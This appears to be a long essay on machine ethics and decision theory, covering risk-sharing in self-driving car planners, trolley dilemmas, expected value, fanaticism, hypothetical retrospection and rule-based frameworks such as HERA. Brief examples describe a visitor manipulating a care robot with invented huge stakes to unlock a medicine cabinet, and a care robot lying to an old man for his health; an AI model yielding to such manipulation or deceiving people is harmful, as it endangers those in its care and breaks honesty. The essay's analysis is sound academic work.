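Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the remaining principles equal weights. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

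Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated crashes gave weaker support for the ethical planner, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners. The team attributes this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

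These results show that counting other people's risks helps, but not that equality or maximin does, because the team did not compare the mixture with a planner that only minimised the sum of the risks. The results also come entirely from simulation. When the Technical University of Munich (2023) announced the work, it said that road tests would follow with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, provide better evidence about the sum rule. Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A car may detect a cyclist clearly while the cyclist cannot tell what the car will do, and a collision would hurt the cyclist far more. Their planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move. Its egoistic setting counts the car's risk, its altruistic setting counts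 everyone else's, and its collective setting averages the two. The collective setting amounts to the sum rule because it gives every risk in an encounter the same weight.

The team simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%, lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, and left total risk the same or lower. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk. It put the car in considerable danger without making others consistently much safer than the collective setting did. So a plain sum can shift risk from other people to the car without a separate term for fairness.

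The collective planner also drove more assertively when it assumed that others could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap under that assumption, but without it slowed down and took a larger gap behind. Tolksdorf and colleagues see this as a socially acceptable kind of self-reflection. Overestimating how well others could see the car would be dangerous, but the simulations could not test for that because the team set the uncertainty levels by hand and the other vehicles followed fixed paths.

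According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner that mixes the rules takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, as they do over manoeuvres 1 and 2. Such conflict is not a fatal flaw, since any compromise has to weigh competing considerations, but the weights need their own justification. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to future studies and a social consensus. They also want to let users choose, which is hard to combine with a consensus, and they cite research in which passengers preferred cars that would protect them at all costs.

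### Whether summing ignores the separateness of persons

Rawls had a deeper objection to the sum than its insensitivity to inequality. It makes sense for one person to accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. Utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were a single person. Rawls concluded that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If a car chooses manoeuvre 1 over manoeuvre 2, one person's risk rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and all the benefit goes to two other people.

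A robot with no projects of its own can avoid the objection that utilitarianism attacks the agent's integrity. Grau, who first published on robots and utilitarianism in 2006, suggests that its makers should keep it without such projects. It might be wrong to create a machine that could ask whether its life was meaningful and then require it to set aside all its projects for the general good.

The separateness of persons still matters when the agent is a robot, because engineers can redesign the robot but not the people it affects. Grau's example is a doctor who kills a healthy, lonely patient and uses his organs to save five others. The patient would be wronged just as much if a surgical robot killed him.

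Grau rejects utilitarian treatment of humans but would allow machines to treat each other on utilitarian grounds. If future robots could feel but lacked individual identities, sacrificing one for several others might be acceptable, but robots with a strong sense of themselves as individuals would deserve the same protection as people.

Not every choice between people raises this objection. In the film *I, Robot*, which Grau discusses, a robot can try to rescue either a man, Del Spooner, with a 45% chance of success, or a young girl, with an 11% chance. It rescues Del, who never forgives it. A utilitarian would choose the girl only if they valued her survival more than four times as highly as Del's. Maximin does not favour her either. Whoever the robot leaves behind has no chance, so the two options tie, and the usual tie-breaker of comparing the next-worst-off person favours Del. The robot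 also does not use the girl to save Del, as the doctor uses his patient, but leaves her because it cannot help both.

Some philosophers would still object that the girl never had a chance. *Should the probabilities count?* (Rasmussen, 2012) discusses the view that when we can save either one person or many, fairness requires a coin toss or some other lottery, and extends the debate to cases involving probabilities. If the robot tossed a coin, Del's chance of survival would be 22.5% and the girl's 5.5%. The expected number of survivors would fall from 0.45 to 0.28, which is a large loss for giving her such a small chance.

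### How consequentialists can reply

A utilitarian can deny that adding up harms merges people into one, and argue that adding is how a machine counts each person's harm equally. The five pedestrians in the crash example have five separate lives to lose, and a rule that gives the same answer whether five or fifty would die seems to take little account of the distinction between them. Critics correctly answer that nobody suffers the total, since each pedestrian can lose only one life, but this does not explain why the fifth pedestrian's death should add nothing to the case for swerving.

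Another reply is to consider many journeys instead of one. If the car repeatedly chooses manoeuvre 1 and the three people are equally likely to be the one at risk, each faces an average risk of 0.03 per journey, compared with 0.04 under manoeuvre 2. In the long run the sum rule is better for everyone, including whoever is worst off, so all three would have reason to agree to it in advance.

This argument is strong when the risks rotate among people, but often they do not. If the person at risk is always the cyclist, she faces a risk of 0.09 every time while the drivers face none. An engineer who wants to use the argument therefore needs records of who bears the risk across a fleet, which a planner that looks at one manoeuvre at a time cannot supply.

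Consequentialists can also reject simple addition and keep the rest of the theory. They can count inequality as bad in itself or give extra weight to the worse off, as in the rule that squares each risk. These changes answer the objection to unfair distributions, but they still allow many small risks to outweigh one large one. With squared risks, 82 people who each face a risk of 0.01 outweigh one person who faces a risk of 0.09. Someone who thinks the doctor's patient has a right not to be killed will want an absolute limit, which adjusting the weights cannot provide.

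Such a limit is easier to state for killing than for risk. Every car journey puts other people in some danger without their individual consent. A car programmed to impose no risk could never drive, so even people who reject adding up benefits and harms across people have to say how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit.

### What crash dilemmas can show about ordinary driving

Philosophers often study these questions using trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that applies such cases to self-driving cars. The book cites a study in which about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it, but only about 10% thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop it.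 Both acts save five people and kill one, so most people are not judging by the number of lives alone.

Dilemmas like these help isolate a principle because they hold everything else fixed, but they do not establish which judgements are correct. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the contrast between the two cases famous, eventually decided that the bystander should not divert the trolley either.

The results of dilemma surveys also depend on the options they offer. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions about which people a self-driving car should spare. In a smaller study, 79.7% preferred to save people of high social status when forced to choose, but the figure fell to 12.7% when participants could choose to treat both sides equally. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still preferred to save the larger group when given this option. But Hölzer thinks they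 may have reversed the result, because the study's supplementary data appear to show 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If so, the study does not support programming cars to save the greater number.

Engineers also have reason for caution because the dilemmas specify who is on the road and what will happen to them, while current cars cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and sometimes cannot tell how many people are ahead. Children are harder to detect because they are small, so a car may treat people unequally even though nobody programmed a preference. Hölzer complains that Paulo and Kirchmair set aside two questions that designers cannot avoid: what moral significance probabilities have, and how to weigh injuries of different severity.

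Those questions come up constantly in ordinary driving, not only in trolley cases. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich points out that even routine decisions about braking and distance determine who faces more risk. Suppose that passing a cyclist slightly closer raises the probability of a collision by one in ten million. No passenger would notice the difference, but a fleet that overtook cyclists a billion times a year would cause a hundred more collisions annually.

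Hölzer recommends that cars brake by default when a crash is imminent instead of taking evasive action. This is sensible for a car that cannot reliably count the people on either side, and it avoids choosing a new victim. But braking still distributes risk, because a hard stop can endanger the vehicle behind. Whether the car can stop in time also depends on its speed, which its designers set when they decided how much delay to accept for the sake of other people's safety.

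## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

A machine should weight outcomes by their probabilities, even though consequentialists ultimately care about what actually happens. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes a 1991 example from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The table uses invented values and treats the relief from A as certain.

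| Drug | If B is the cure (0.5) | If C is the cure (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that it is not the best drug. A machine that maximised its chance of picking the best drug would never prescribe A, because B and C each have a one-half chance of being the best and A has none. It would kill half its patients. If p is the probability that B is the cure, B has a higher expected value than A only when 100p − 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 80, so a machine that maximised expected value would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before prescribing it.

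Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives a case with the same structure. Floodwater is rising around ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, although we can be certain that closing one of the other two would save all ten.

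The option that would actually turn out best still matters when a machine decides whether to gather information. If a blood test could identify the cure, Jill could be sure of 100 points instead of 80, so she should order the test if its drawbacks amount to less than 20 points.

### The best act and the reasonable act

Parfit calls an act objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what there is reason to believe. For an act consequentialist, the objectively right act has the best actual outcome, and the subjectively right act has the greatest expected goodness. Saying that a machine "does the right act" is therefore ambiguous. If "right" means objectively right, a machine that prescribes A is certain to fail. A designer can at most promise that the machine will do what is reasonable on its evidence.

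Some philosophers keep the word "right" for the act that is actually best. Fred Feldman discussed a case like Jackson's and concluded that the doctor ought to prescribe the best drug. Mason grants that the example does not refute Feldman, because people use "right" both ways. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, it would be natural for her to say that B would have been the right one, and for John to say that prescribing it would have been wrong.

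Michael Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that we ought to do what is morally most reasonable to choose, and he thinks Jackson's case does refute the objective view. A review of his later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains why the case needs a drug that Jill knows is second best. A doctor who merely withholds a risky drug does not know whether withholding it is best, so she is not choosing something she believes to be wrong. Jill, however, knows that drug A is not best. If "ought" meant "has the best actual outcome", a conscientious doctor in her position would knowingly do what she ought not to do by choosing drug A.

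Engineers don't need to resolve the dispute over the word, but they have to decide whose beliefs count. Suppose that faulty training data lead a prescribing machine to assign a 99% probability to B being the cure, when the evidence supports only 50%. The machine calculates a score of 89 for B and prescribes it. If subjective rightness depended on the agent's actual beliefs, the machine would have acted rightly. Parfit's definition rules this out because unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act, and Mason likewise asks what a reasonable agent would believe. This stricter standard suits machines better because it gives the manufacturer a reason to check the machine's probabilities before a patient takes the drug.

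However, a machine cannot always follow the stricter standard. In an example Mason adapts from Holly Smith, Jill can choose among three treatments. With the first, the patient will probably lose a foot. Of the other two, one is a cure and the other is fatal. A better reasoner could work out from Jill's evidence which is the cure, but Jill cannot. A colleague then tells her that the first treatment is not the most reasonable choice. This is true, but it doesn't help Jill, and she still should not gamble on the other two. A machine with the same limitation should pass the evidence to someone who can interpret it, or take the safer option if there is no time.

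### Indifference to risk

Expected value is an average, so it ranks a safe option and a risky one equally when their averages match. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may also care about how widely the possible outcomes vary. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a value of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of failing (value 1), a 0.5 chance of moderate success (4), a 0.29 chance of great success (6) and a 0.01 chance of amazing success (7). Its expected value is 4.01, so the start-up ranks higher under the expected-value rule, by 0.01.

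Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. A function r, which represents the person's attitude to risk, turns the probability of getting at least that improvement into a weight. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². The start-up guarantees 1, has a 0.8 chance of adding 3, a 0.3 chance of adding a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of adding a final 1:

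1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) ≈ 3.10

The stable job still scores 4, so the cautious person takes it. If r(p) = p, the calculation gives ordinary expected utility.

One argument for this theory comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose you can have an OK prize for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of the OK prize, a 10% chance of a good one and a 1% chance of a bad one. You might well take the certain prize. Now suppose you choose between an 11% chance of the OK prize and a 10% chance of the good one, with the bad prize otherwise. Here you might prefer the chance of the good prize. If you maximize expected value and the bad prize is worth 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × OK to be greater than 0.10 × Good, and the second requires the opposite, so no values fit both. Buchak's formula fits both preferences if r(p) = p² and the good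 prize is worth twice the OK one.

A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists two other responses. One is that the preferences are irrational. The other is that the description leaves something out, such as the disappointment of losing a prize you could have had for certain.

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that Buchak's theory violates a principle called Betweenness, which requires anyone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to randomising over them. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 or nothing scores 25, the same as a certain 25. But tossing a coin to decide between the two scores only 18.75. A machine using this r would therefore give up as much as 6.25 points to avoid tossing a coin between options it rates as equal.

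Caution can also waste a lot of good when many people use the same machine. Suppose a care robot can choose a treatment worth 40 for certain or one with an even chance of 100 or nothing. Using the squared weights, it would choose the certain 40. Over 10,000 unrelated cases, though, the gamble would average very close to 50, so the fleet would lose about 100,000 points to avoid a risk that is tiny relative to the total. This argument fails when failures are correlated. If every robot misreads the same drug label, the errors don't average out, and the manufacturer has much more reason for caution.

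### Tiny chances of enormous value

A machine must choose between a certain value of 500 and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹², with nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000, so the expected-value rule selects it, and the machine almost certainly ends up with nothing. Jeremy could not represent this chance because it has only three fixed likelihoods, but a more accurate machine could.

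*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a choice between two charitable uses of $2,000. One is to buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death. The other is to fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value however small that chance is, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people.

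People could exploit a robot that maximizes expected value by inventing enormous stakes. A visitor might tell a care robot that a trillion people will die unless it unlocks the medicine cabinet. The robot can defend itself by giving less credence to bigger claims. If it gives this one a probability of one in 10¹⁵, the threat adds only a thousandth of an expected death to the calculation. This works as long as the robot's probabilities shrink faster than the claimed death tolls grow, but the expected-value formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

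Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of resolving this paradox is unattractive.

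A theory that approves all the trades is, in their terms, reckless. A theory that rejects one of them is timid, because it passes up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to approve each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

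The most obvious fix is to cap value. Suppose the value of saving x lives is 1,000x / (x + 1,000), which approaches but never reaches 1,000. Saving 500 people for certain is now worth about 333, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹² is worth about a millionth. But if the negative of the same formula applies to deaths, 100,000 certain deaths score −990.1, while a 99% chance of a million deaths scores −989.0. The machine would choose the second option, because further deaths barely change the score once the number is large. A designer could leave harms uncapped, but then a tiny chance of preventing 10¹² deaths would dominate the calculation again.

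Beckstead and Thomas point out another problem with a ceiling on the total value of the world. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies, the world would already be near the ceiling, and helping hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost nothing. The designer could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference each act makes, but then the machine's priorities would depend on how someone divided the work into acts. On the formula above, two rescues of 1,000 people would score 500 each, or 1,000 in total, while a single rescue of 2,000 would score 667.

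Another repair is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. But anyone can divide a likely outcome into many unlikely ones. Ten more years of life could unfold in many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a machine that ignored them all would assign no value to the ten years. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, however, tail discounting is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader worse off.

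When machines are deployed in large numbers, the worst problem with ignoring small probabilities is that they add up. A car that ignored every risk below one in a million would never give cyclists the little extra room that prevents many collisions across a fleet.

Buchak's risk-averse weighting does not solve the problem either if value has no upper limit. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of only 10⁻¹⁸, but that chance of a prize worth more than 5 × 10²⁰ still outweighs the certain 500.

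Wilkinson concludes that we should accept the gambles, because the alternatives are worse and our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These findings are good reasons to distrust a gut reaction to Dyson's Wager, Wilkinson's name for the bednet case, but they do not show that people who understood the probabilities would fund the research.

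Other positions are less drastic. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle view, on which an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so neither option has to rank above the other. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people can stop using decision theory when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. A person can then fall back on common sense, but a program needs an instruction about when to stop calculating and what to do instead, and a threshold in that instruction could bring back the same problems.

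Designers of a care robot can avoid most of this by leaving out of its model any outcome that affects trillions of people, since nothing the robot does is likely to affect so many. The same exclusion would be dangerous in a machine that runs a virus laboratory.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations assume that the machine has a probability for each outcome, but often it has only a vague idea of how likely each one is. In the 1960s the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent noticed that readers of intelligence reports interpreted words like "probable" differently, so he assigned each word a range of probabilities. "Almost certain", for example, meant 93%, give or take 6%.

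A phrase like "almost certain" can cover too wide a range of probabilities to settle a choice. If Jill is "almost certain" that B is the cure, that could mean anything from 87% to 99%, which gives B an expected value between −43 and 89. A's is 80. A machine that replaced the phrase with the midpoint, 93%, would give B an expected value of 23 and confidently prescribe A. A seems to be the right choice, but the machine's confidence is unwarranted because B is better at some probabilities in the range.

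One way to manage without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mason suggests that this may sometimes be more appropriate than expected value, for instance when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The rule gives the right answer for Jill. But the care robot deciding whether to phone a woman's daughter would phone every morning, because the worst result of phoning was −20 and that of waiting was −60. It would phone even with overwhelming evidence that the woman was only asleep, as long as a fall remained possible.

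*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Umberto Grandi and colleagues for evaluating plans without probabilities when the actions of other agents are uncertain. The method lets an agent assume the best, assume the worst, or try to avoid blame.

### Choosing what one could defend afterwards

Suppose Jill prescribes A and then learns that B was the cure. She can still defend her decision, because when she made it, B was a terrible risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this kind of defence into a general method called hypothetical retrospection. Before acting, you imagine looking back from each important way things might turn out and ask whether you could still justify your choice. Hansson asks whether the decision was flawed given what the person knew at the time, rather than whether they would regret it, because people often regret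 decisions over things they could not have known.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into a program. A person supplies the options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities. The program then goes through these steps:

1. Take one possible outcome of an option and suppose that it has happened.
2. Compare it with each possible outcome of every other option. Ask whether the other outcome is better.
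3. If so, ask whether the other option also had better prospects at the time of the decision.
4. If both answers are yes, record a complaint against the outcome.
5. Add up the probabilities of all the option's outcomes that have no complaint against them. This total is the option's acceptability.
6. Choose the option with the greatest acceptability.

The meaning of "better" depends on the moral theory. For a utilitarian, it means more utility in step 2 and more expected utility in step 3. For a theory that forbids certain things, the program checks whether the outcome broke a rule that the other did not, and whether the option was more likely to break it.

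The test case is an automated university library. A student logs on the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which would use the other students' data without their consent, or ignore the borrowing records. If it recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of using it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54. The recommendation also creates a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

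Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values. The expected values below follow from their probabilities.

| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, and others finding out is worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, but finding out is worth −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
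| Finding out is immeasurably more important than passing | None on a single scale | None on a single scale | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54, leaving out the rule | 0.30 | Ignore |

In the first row, if the system ignores the book and the student fails, the program compares this with the outcome in which the system recommended the book and the student passed. It records a complaint because that outcome is better and recommending had better prospects. The student may also fail after a recommendation when she might have passed without one, but the program then records no complaint because ignoring the book had worse prospects. Recommending the book has an acceptability of 1, and ignoring it has only 0.3.

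In the first three rows, the program chooses the option with the higher expected value, as it always will when there is a single scale of utility, no forbidden outcome and no tie. The option with the highest expected value can never receive a complaint, because no other option had better prospects. Every other option must receive at least one, because the best option could not have a higher average unless one of its outcomes was better than one of theirs. On a single scale, looking back therefore does not make the program more cautious. It would still give up a certain 500 for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹², and the choice would be defensible afterwards whatever the outcome.

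The fourth row departs from expected value by sorting utilities into classes. In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is worth more, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth. The program therefore lets designers put the holiday in a higher class, which takes priority over any lower one. In the library, others finding out is in the higher class, so the system would ignore the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a billion.

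Classes make the problem of tiny probabilities worse. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the program prioritises a higher class however unlikely it is, and that a small chance of a holiday is a weak reason to give up free apples for life. They conclude that expected utility still has a role.

In the last row, every outcome of recommending the book involves misusing data, so every outcome receives a complaint and the option's acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book keeps an acceptability of 0.3, because the outcome where the student fails still receives a complaint. (In the published pseudocode, opposing complaints from the two theories cancel out, which would raise the 0.3 to 1 without changing the choice.) The program treats both theories equally here, an approach to moral uncertainty that the 2025 paper extends from single acts to plans.

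The later version multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of complaints against it, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. The number of complaints can affect the choice when every plan receives some. Splitting one good outcome of a rival plan into two that differ slightly in value can double the number of complaints the rival produces, even though its prospects are nearly the same. Ignoring small probabilities led to a similar problem.

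The method's main practical advantage is that it produces reasons people can recognise. A library system could tell the student that it withheld the recommendation because making it would have meant misusing other people's data. Kolker and colleagues think this resembles the way people argue about decisions. That is plausible, but they tested the program on an invented case and did not test people's reactions to its explanations.

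A rule in this program is also weaker than the word "forbidden" suggests. If the system were unsure whether recommending the book would break the law, the program would record complaints only against the outcomes in which the law was broken. With a 60% chance of a violation, recommending would have an acceptability of 0.4 and ignoring would still have 0.3. The system would therefore recommend the book to help one student pass an exam, even though doing so would probably break the law.

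## Limiting the calculation with rules and rights

In the library program, a rule against breaking the law gave way when a violation was only 60% likely. Many people think that some rules about how to treat others should be much firmer, and that act consequentialism has no place for them. If killing one person would save five, act consequentialism normally requires it. A machine that follows the theory will break any promise when doing so brings slightly more good. It will also use people, as in Hooker and Kim's example of a company that sends a manager to prison by falsely testifying that she committed fraud, in order to satisfy the media and raise the share price. If enough shareholders each gain a little, their combined gain outweighs the harm to her.

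The objection applies even if the arithmetic is correct. If the shareholders gain more than the manager loses, and nobody ever finds out that she was framed, she still has a complaint, and showing her the figures does not answer it. People who believe in rights conclude that there is a constraint against framing her, meaning a rule that forbids the act even when it would have the best consequences.

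Consequentialists often reply that such acts rarely have the best consequences. Patients would avoid a hospital that killed some of them for their organs, and more people would die as a result. This reply is stronger for robots than for doctors, because thousands of robots may run the same program and somebody will eventually read it. But it does not cover a killing that stays secret, and the consequentialist has to accept that such a killing may be right.

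Another reply is to put rights into the value function. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", and *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) implements a version of it in a program. A machine that only minimised rights violations would not frame a manager for money, but it would frame one manager to stop other companies from framing two. Believers in constraints reject that as well.

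Consequentialists can also point out that nearly everyone accepts some deaths for small benefits. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, observe that delivering aspirin for headaches adds traffic that is bound to kill a few people, yet hardly anyone would stop the deliveries. They suggest that a death may matter more when we know who will die. If so, the case of the manager differs from the aspirin case because the company knows whom it is sending to prison. Designers of machines usually don't know who the victims will be, which makes it harder to say which constraints apply to them.

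### Filters, penalties and conflicts

A designer who wants to keep the calculation but limit it has three main choices:

- **Filter:** remove every option that breaks a rule, then choose the best of the rest.
- **Penalty:** subtract a fixed amount for each broken rule, then choose the option with the highest score.
- **Conflicts only:** follow the rules, and compare totals only when every option breaks one.

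Suppose a care robot has promised to sit with a dying woman until her son arrives. Staying is worth 20. Leaving would let the robot serve lunch on time, which is worth 2 for each resident, or save a choking resident, which is worth 1,000. The penalty for breaking a promise is 50.

| What leaving would achieve | Value of leaving | No rule | Penalty | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch on time for 20 residents | 40 | Leave | Stay | Stay |
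| Lunch on time for 40 residents | 80 | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Saving a choking resident | 1,000 | Leave | Leave | Stay |

With the penalty, the robot abandons the woman once more than 35 people are waiting for lunch. Hooker and Kim object to this feature in the manager's case because they do not see why a person's protection should depend on how many others would gain. The filter removes that dependence, but it keeps the robot at the woman's bedside even when someone down the corridor is choking.

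The designer could add a rule that the robot must help anyone in mortal danger. When a resident is choking, both options then break a rule, so a simple filter removes both. Della Foresta fears this kind of deadlock in rule-following machines. A robot that calculates only when rules conflict would compare 1,000 with 20 and go to the choking resident, but would keep its promise however many people wanted lunch. This robot gives the most plausible answer in all three cases, but only because the designer thought to include the rule about mortal danger.

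Uncertainty makes filters harder to design. A designer can multiply a penalty by the probability of a violation, so a 1% chance of breaking the promise subtracts half a point. A filter needs a cut-off, because nearly every option has some chance of breaking a rule. But ignored risks add up here too. With a cut-off of 1%, a robot that took a hundred separate risks of 0.9% would have about a 60% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

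### Several principles on one causal model

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software that checks the same act against several moral principles. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agent". For each situation, a person writes a causal model that lists the possible actions, their consequences and what causes what. The model also gives a value to each consequence and records what the agent intends by each action. Every statement in the basic model is either true or false, without probabilities. HERA then tests whether an action satisfies the logical formula for each principle.

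The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value. The Pareto principle permits it unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
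3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The act's direct consequences are good overall.

Lindner and colleagues applied the principles to three dilemmas. In one, a care robot gets an unmotivated old man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. The totals below follow from their values.

| Act | Total if done | Total if not | Utilitarian choice | Pareto choice | Double effect |
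|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley from five people towards one | 4 | −4 | Act | Either | Permits the act |
| Throw the biggest person off a sinking boat to save three others | 2 | −4 | Act | Act | Permits the act |
| Lie to the old man for the sake of his health | 4 | −5 | Act | Either | Forbids the act |

The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because the man's false belief is bad and is the means of getting him to exercise. In the trolley case, the one person's death is a side effect and does not help save the five.

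The verdict on the boat is more surprising, because throwing a man into the sea looks like a clear case of using him. HERA permits it because he would have drowned anyway. It counts one thing as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first, so throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death. This test fails badly, for example, when two robots each give a patient a lethal dose. The patient would have died even if one robot had not given its dose, so neither robot counts as the cause. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but leave them out as irrelevant to their purposes.

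The constraint also depends on the value function. Lindner and colleagues gave the false belief a value of −1. If they had given it 0, the lie would have involved no bad means, and double effect would have permitted it. The principle therefore cannot protect anyone from a harm that the designer forgot to score.

A rule can also wrongly forbid an action. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a smart home, built with a later version of HERA called Juno, that followed double effect and would not evacuate during a fire. This can happen if a designer gives injury a negative value but forgets to give safety a positive one. Evacuating the house then has no good consequence for the agent to intend, so it fails the third condition.

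HERA does not rank its principles. Lindner and colleagues think that an act may be acceptable to more people if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree. Their prototype, IMMANUEL, can also explain which condition an act violates. HERA is therefore more useful as an adviser than as a controller, since a robot with no time to ask needs some way to choose between conflicting verdicts. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes a later addition to the library, a principle that forbids treating people merely as means.

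### A choice between three treatments

Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to infer why an act is wrong. They criticise earlier systems in which the programmer labelled an act "intentional killing" and the program applied a rule against intentional killing. Their program has separate parts for what happens, what causes what, what is good and what is right, so a user can change one part and keep the others.

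They tested it on a case in which a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments. Of every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. However, 30 of the 50 patients Gamma cures recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures minus deaths | −5 | 5 | 20 |
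| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Avoid the worst possible consequence | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Never cause a death | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Double effect rules out Alpha because it kills more people than it cures, and Gamma because the deaths are a means to the cures. A machine that used double effect as a filter and then maximised would therefore choose Beta. A machine that subtracted a penalty for using the deaths as a means would choose Gamma unless the penalty was more than 15.

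The rule against causing a death forbids every treatment available to the doctor. This leaves the doctor with no permitted option because Berreby and colleagues did not include treating nobody, which would satisfy the rule.

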